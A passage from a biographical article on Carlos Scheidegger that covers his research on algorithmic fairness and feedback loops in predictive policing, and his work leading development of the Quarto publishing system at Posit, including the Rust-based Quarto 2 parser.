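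Poe and El Mestari criticized the paper from the opposite direction. They argued that the construct space is unknowable, and that including it encourages researchers to treat real differences between groups as measurement errors. They added that a lender may care about whether people repay their loans rather than about abstract creditworthiness. This last point is a good one when the outcome can be measured directly. But evidence can sometimes shed light on the construct space. Friedler and colleagues cited research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, worked differently for African-American students. Where no such research exists, a designer can use their framework to work out what follows from an assumption, but not to decide whether to believe it.

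### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Both of these papers treated the data as given. In predictive policing, however, the algorithm's decisions affect which data it receives next, creating a feedback loop. A program sends officers where it expects crime, then learns from the crimes they record there. It receives no such records from places the officers did not visit. Lum and Isaac had shown in a 2016 simulation of Oakland, California, that a commercial program called PredPol could keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rate. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign and colleagues, including Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, set out to explain mathematically why this happens.

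They imagined a police force with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the model draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the model adds another ball of the same colour. The goal is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

If the districts have equal crime rates, the share of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely in the long run, so the split doesn't reflect the districts' equal crime rates.

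If the rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. B has 52.4% of the crime and should get the same share of the patrols. Starting from an even split, B would supply about 52.4% of the new balls. But once B has 52.4% of the patrols, it supplies almost 55% of the new balls, because officers now visit B more often and also find slightly more crime per visit. B's share keeps rising, and in the long run every patrol goes there.

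The team then ran the model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, 609 in one and 379 in the other, and used estimates of daily drug use as the true crime rates. On those estimates, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending 100% of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents, which the police learn about whether or not a patrol is nearby, reduced the error but did not remove it.

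These figures come from the urn model. When the team simulated PredPol itself using only crimes found by officers, it still failed, but its predictions fluctuated wildly from run to run instead of settling on one area as the theory might suggest.

Their correction discards some of the incidents that officers find, and a larger share of them where officers patrol most. If A gets 90% of the patrols and B gets 10%, the system drops 90% of the incidents found in A and 10% of those found in B. The extra patrols in A and the extra deletions then cancel out, so the remaining records reflect the crime rates. Reports from residents need no filtering, since patrols don't determine where they come from. In simulations, the corrected urn moved towards the right share, and PredPol's predictions still fluctuated, but around that share. A police department could apply the correction without access to the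 software's code, because it changes only the input data.

The correction removes the bias caused by where officers go, but not bias in what they record there. It assumes that both discovered and reported incidents track true crime rates. If officers arrest people in one district for things they overlook in another, or if residents in one district rarely call the police, the corrected system will learn the wrong rates. Ensign and colleagues called this one of their most crucial assumptions, cited considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and warned that their solution might fail if the assumption didn't hold. The case for the feedback loop is therefore stronger than the case for the correction, because the loop appeared even when the team assumed that incidents were recorded with perfect accuracy.

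### Auditing, explanations and networks

In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016), Scheidegger and his co-authors adapted the repair method to measure how much a model depends on an attribute, by removing traces of the attribute from the data and seeing how far the model's accuracy falls. In 2019 the three collaborators and others compared fairness methods and found that the results could change with how researchers prepared the data or split them into training and test sets. In 2020 the three and Elizabeth Kumar criticised the use of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among a model's inputs. They argued that the method has mathematical problems as a measure of importance and doesn't necessarily give people the explanations they need. That year they also won a National Science Foundation grant to study whether a person's position in a network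 such as LinkedIn can confer privilege much as social class does, and whether recommendation algorithms could stop giving the best-connected people even more connections.

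## Posit and Quarto, and what he has said about AI

In October 2020, while still an associate professor, Scheidegger told the University of Arizona that academia had its share of nonsense but was "overwhelmingly a net positive for the world". He said that few other places let people set their own goals and also give them the means to reach them. By December 2024 he was introducing himself on Talk Python as a "recovering academic" and saying, without giving details, that much of academia had not been a great fit for him. The remarks are compatible, since he could value what universities do for the world without wanting to work in one. He had contacted JJ Allaire, whom he knew from his AT&T years, heard about Quarto and decided to join.

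In the 2024 interview, he said he had joined the company about two and a half years earlier, which means mid-2022. In Posit's *Quarto with the Quarto team*, a December 2022 discussion, a former computer science professor who is evidently Scheidegger said he had joined about a year and a half before, or mid-2021. The discussion's automatic transcript may contain errors. The host introduced him as recently out of academia, which fits mid-2022 slightly better. According to RStudio's author page *J.J. Allaire*, the company announced its new name, Posit, on 27 July 2022 and Quarto the day after.

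Posit's staff page lists him as a Senior Principal Software Engineer, and in a September 2025 talk he called himself Quarto's technical lead. In the 2022 discussion, he said that combining documents with computations in a reproducible, shareable way had been "near and dear to my heart for easily 15 years", which goes back to his work on VisTrails.

### From source file to finished page

Quarto grew out of R Markdown, Allaire's earlier system for mixing text with code in R. Allaire said on Talk Python that R accounted for only about 10% of the possible uses, so he wanted a version that also worked with Python, Julia and other languages. Quarto is free and open source. Users place blocks of code between paragraphs written in Markdown, a plain-text format that uses asterisks to mark italics, for example. They can also start from a Jupyter notebook, which many Python users already use to combine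 code and results.

Suppose an analyst has a file of 1,000 flights and wants to report what share of them left more than 15 minutes late. The document has a heading, a sentence of explanation and this Python code:

```python
import pandas
flights = pandas.read_csv("flights.csv")
late = flights[flights["delay"] > 15]
print(len(late) / len(flights))
```

The analyst then runs the command `quarto render`, which starts four steps:

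1. Quarto finds the code and passes it to Jupyter, which runs it.
2. Jupyter returns the result. If 180 flights were late, this is 0.18, and Quarto inserts it into the text below the code.
3. Pandoc, a free program that converts documents between formats, reads the combined text and turns it into a tree of headings, paragraphs and other parts. Small programs called filters then adjust the tree, for instance to number the figures.
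4. Pandoc writes the tree out as a web page, a Word file or an e-book. For a PDF, a typesetting program does the final layout.

If next month's file has 210 late flights out of 1,000, the analyst renders the document again and the page shows 0.21, without anyone copying the number by hand. The analyst can also hide the code for readers who only want the finished report. On Talk Python, Quarto's developers roughly guessed that this is 80 to 85% of readers. A figure on a Quarto website can link to the notebook that produced it.

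Quarto keeps some parts of this computation and loses others:

| Part of the computation | What remains after rendering |
|---|---|
| The code, including the 15-minute limit | Stays in the source file, and on the page if the author shows it |
| The flight data | Only the file name, unless the author shares the file |
| The versions of Python and pandas | Nothing, unless the author records them |
| An earlier attempt with a 30-minute limit | Nothing, unless the author saved it, for example with the version-control program Git |

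If a later version of pandas read blank cells differently, the same document could produce a different share of late flights, and a reader couldn't tell why from the source file alone. VisTrails would have kept the 30-minute attempt automatically, whereas with Quarto it is kept only if the author saves it.

Sharing results across a long project is also difficult because Quarto runs each chapter of a book separately, so a table computed in chapter 1 is not available in chapter 2. Its predecessor for books, bookdown, ran the whole book as one document. In the 2022 discussion, the team suggested putting shared code into a file that every chapter includes, but then every chapter runs it again. Authors can also save results and check for them before recomputing. Version 1.3 added a way to embed a result from a finished notebook without rerunning it, which saves time, but the result is only as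 current as the notebook's last run. The team acknowledged that it did not yet have a general way to manage dependencies between computations.

### Speed

Scheidegger spent much of 2025 improving Quarto's performance, work he described in a five-minute conference talk, *What we're doing to make Quarto fast(er)* (2025). In 2024, Pandoc took up about two thirds of the rendering time and Quarto's own code the rest. After much work on the Pandoc side, Quarto's 400-document website took 4 minutes and 45 seconds to render, or 0.7 seconds per document. That was about 30% faster than with version 1.6, but still a long wait for someone who has changed one page.

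Scheidegger took about two months to work out what was using the time. Pandoc still accounted for about half of it, and reading the input alone took 20% of the total. He was writing a replacement for that step in Rust, a programming language known for speed, and the replacement ran about 100 times faster.

The effect on total rendering time is much smaller. Reading took about 57 of the website's 285 seconds, so cutting it to half a second would reduce the total by about a fifth, to roughly 229 seconds. In *Quarto 2*, a post on the new parser, Scheidegger (2026) gave a higher estimate, that parsing, the step that works out a document's structure, takes about a third of rendering time. Even then, instant parsing would make the site render only 1.5 times as fast.

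The larger gains would have to come from rendering fewer pages and working on several at once. If an author changes a page's title, the menus on other pages may have to change too. Quarto 1 can only learn how pages are related by running them through Pandoc, which is slow, so it often renders extra pages as a precaution. A fast parser could find these relationships before rendering. Scheidegger presented this in the talk as the next step and gave no timings for it.

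### Markdown without syntax errors

In February 2025, in the developer note *A stand-alone surface syntax definition for Quarto*, Scheidegger called the existing reader "too slow, buggy, and hard to extend". He also criticized a principle of CommonMark, a widely used specification of Markdown, that any sequence of characters is a valid document. He called this principle "fundamentally misguided". Under it, a typing mistake produces the wrong output and no error message.

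His example is a warning box, which starts with a line of three colons and settings such as `appearance="minimal"`. If the author adds spaces around the equals sign, Pandoc no longer recognises the box and prints the colons as ordinary text. Quarto 1 tries to remove such spaces first, but Scheidegger considered these repairs unreliable. In a 2023 talk, he had made a similar complaint about PDFs and recommended the new typesetting system Typst to people stuck on LaTeX's "inscrutable" error messages.

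The new parser has a formal grammar, so a document can contain syntax errors. If someone types `I _accidentally forgot to end this emphasis.`, Quarto 2 marks the opening underscore and the point where the paragraph ended without a second one. The drawback is that authors get no finished page until they fix the mistake. Scheidegger reported that the team's early experience with this was not overly cumbersome, and that it exposed several errors that reviewers had missed on Quarto's own website. People with hundreds of old documents may find it more of a nuisance than the developers did.

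The grammar also has to resolve ambiguities in Markdown. Carets mark superscripts, so `^hello^beautiful^world^` could mean one superscript inside another, or two separate superscripts with an ordinary word between them. The new parser closes a superscript as soon as it can, so it produces two separate superscripts.

To check that such choices would not change too many existing documents, the team generated random documents and compared its parser's results with those of a CommonMark parser. Scheidegger wrote in *More on quarto-markdown, and our syntax for editorial marks* (2025) that the results were identical for a large subset of CommonMark documents, though he had no formal analysis to share yet.

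### Keeping track of the source

A useful error message has to point to the right place in the author's file, even when the problem only shows up late in the process. Pandoc makes this hard because it turns both `*hello*` and `_hello_` into the same emphasised word in its tree, with no record of which one the author typed. Scheidegger called Pandoc "a brilliant design" and did not regard this as a fault, because its purpose is to keep input and output formats independent of each other. But it had caused trouble for years. Quarto's shortcodes, brief commands that insert things such as videos, at first went through Pandoc's parser as ordinary text, and Quarto could not always reconstruct the original characters afterwards. The team then added a step before Pandoc to protect the shortcodes, and had to keep adjusting it as Pandoc changed.

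Quarto 2 attaches a source location to every part of the tree and keeps it through the later steps. If a page template uses an author's greeting that the document does not define, the user gets a warning with the line and column in the template. Pandoc can still read the tree because it ignores the fields that hold the locations.

The Quarto developers call part of this "provenance tracking". Their code distinguishes text that comes straight from a file, text cut from a longer passage, text joined from several pieces and text that a filter created. This is narrower than the provenance in Scheidegger's thesis because it traces where the words on a page came from but does not record how someone arrived at a number.

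### Writing together

The same source locations should help people edit a document together. Quarto 1's visual editor, which looks like a word processor, works badly when one colleague uses it and another edits the Markdown directly, because a small visual change can rewrite much of the source file. Quarto 2 uses the source locations to change only the necessary characters.

In *What's next*, the April post that announced Quarto 2, Scheidegger (2026) also promised an editor that lets several people work on a document at once, on the web or from the command line. It will have an open-source base, and Posit plans to sell hosted project management on top. In the 2022 discussion, several users had already asked for a way to work with Google Docs, and the team said it would love to offer one but had no plans to. In August 2026, R for the Rest of Us' *What's New in R* (2026) summarised Nicola Rennie's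 survey of ways to share a Quarto document with people who don't write code. Rennie found no clearly great option but thought the new editor might eventually solve the problem.

### Whether Quarto 2 is out

The project's scope grew. In February 2025, the plan was a separate program that would read Markdown and pass the result to Pandoc. In September, Scheidegger hoped to include it in Quarto 1.9 in early 2026. By December, he would say only that if 1.9 included it, users would have to turn it on themselves, and he stressed that the team had no plans to remove Pandoc in the next five years. The project announced in April 2026 was a full rewrite in Rust. He said the remaining problems "can't be solved incrementally", given the size of the team. Quarto 2 will still include Pandoc for some tasks, and the team wants existing projects and extensions to work in it, though Scheidegger expected gaps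 at first. He hopes the new system will remain useful for 10 to 20 years.

He also wrote in April that he expected no public release for at least six months. In July the Quarto team offered experimental copies to early testers but warned that the software was not ready for production use. Posit then scheduled Scheidegger to introduce Quarto Hub, an open-source and hosted platform, at its conference on 16 September, according to the agenda in Posit's *So Much to See, So Little Time*.

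The six months ended in October without a general release. On 2 November, Posit's news feed *Publishing* (2026) announced Quarto 1.11 as the version all users should install. This version accepts Quarto 2's syntax for definition lists, so authors can prepare documents for both versions. For now, only testers can try the faster parsing and better Markdown errors.

### Artificial intelligence

Scheidegger's clearest public remark on AI comes from the 2020 interview with the University of Arizona. Describing his fairness research, he said machine learning "can produce bad societal outcomes if we are not exceedingly careful". This was two years before ChatGPT, and he was talking about systems that score and sort people. He did not discuss AI in his 2025 talk on performance or in the two 2026 posts on Quarto 2. He does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI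 governance.

CoCalc's *Claude Code Setup*, a copy of notes from the Quarto repository, describes how the Quarto team has prepared the project for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Whenever a developer starts the agent, it loads an overview of the software's structure, build commands and conventions. Further instructions load only when relevant, so an agent that edits a filter also gets the team's rules for filters. The notes do not show how much of the code agents write or how Scheidegger himself uses agents.

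Users will also be able to connect their own AI tools to Quarto 2. The July test version included a server that connects AI programs to Quarto Hub through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving such programs access to other software.
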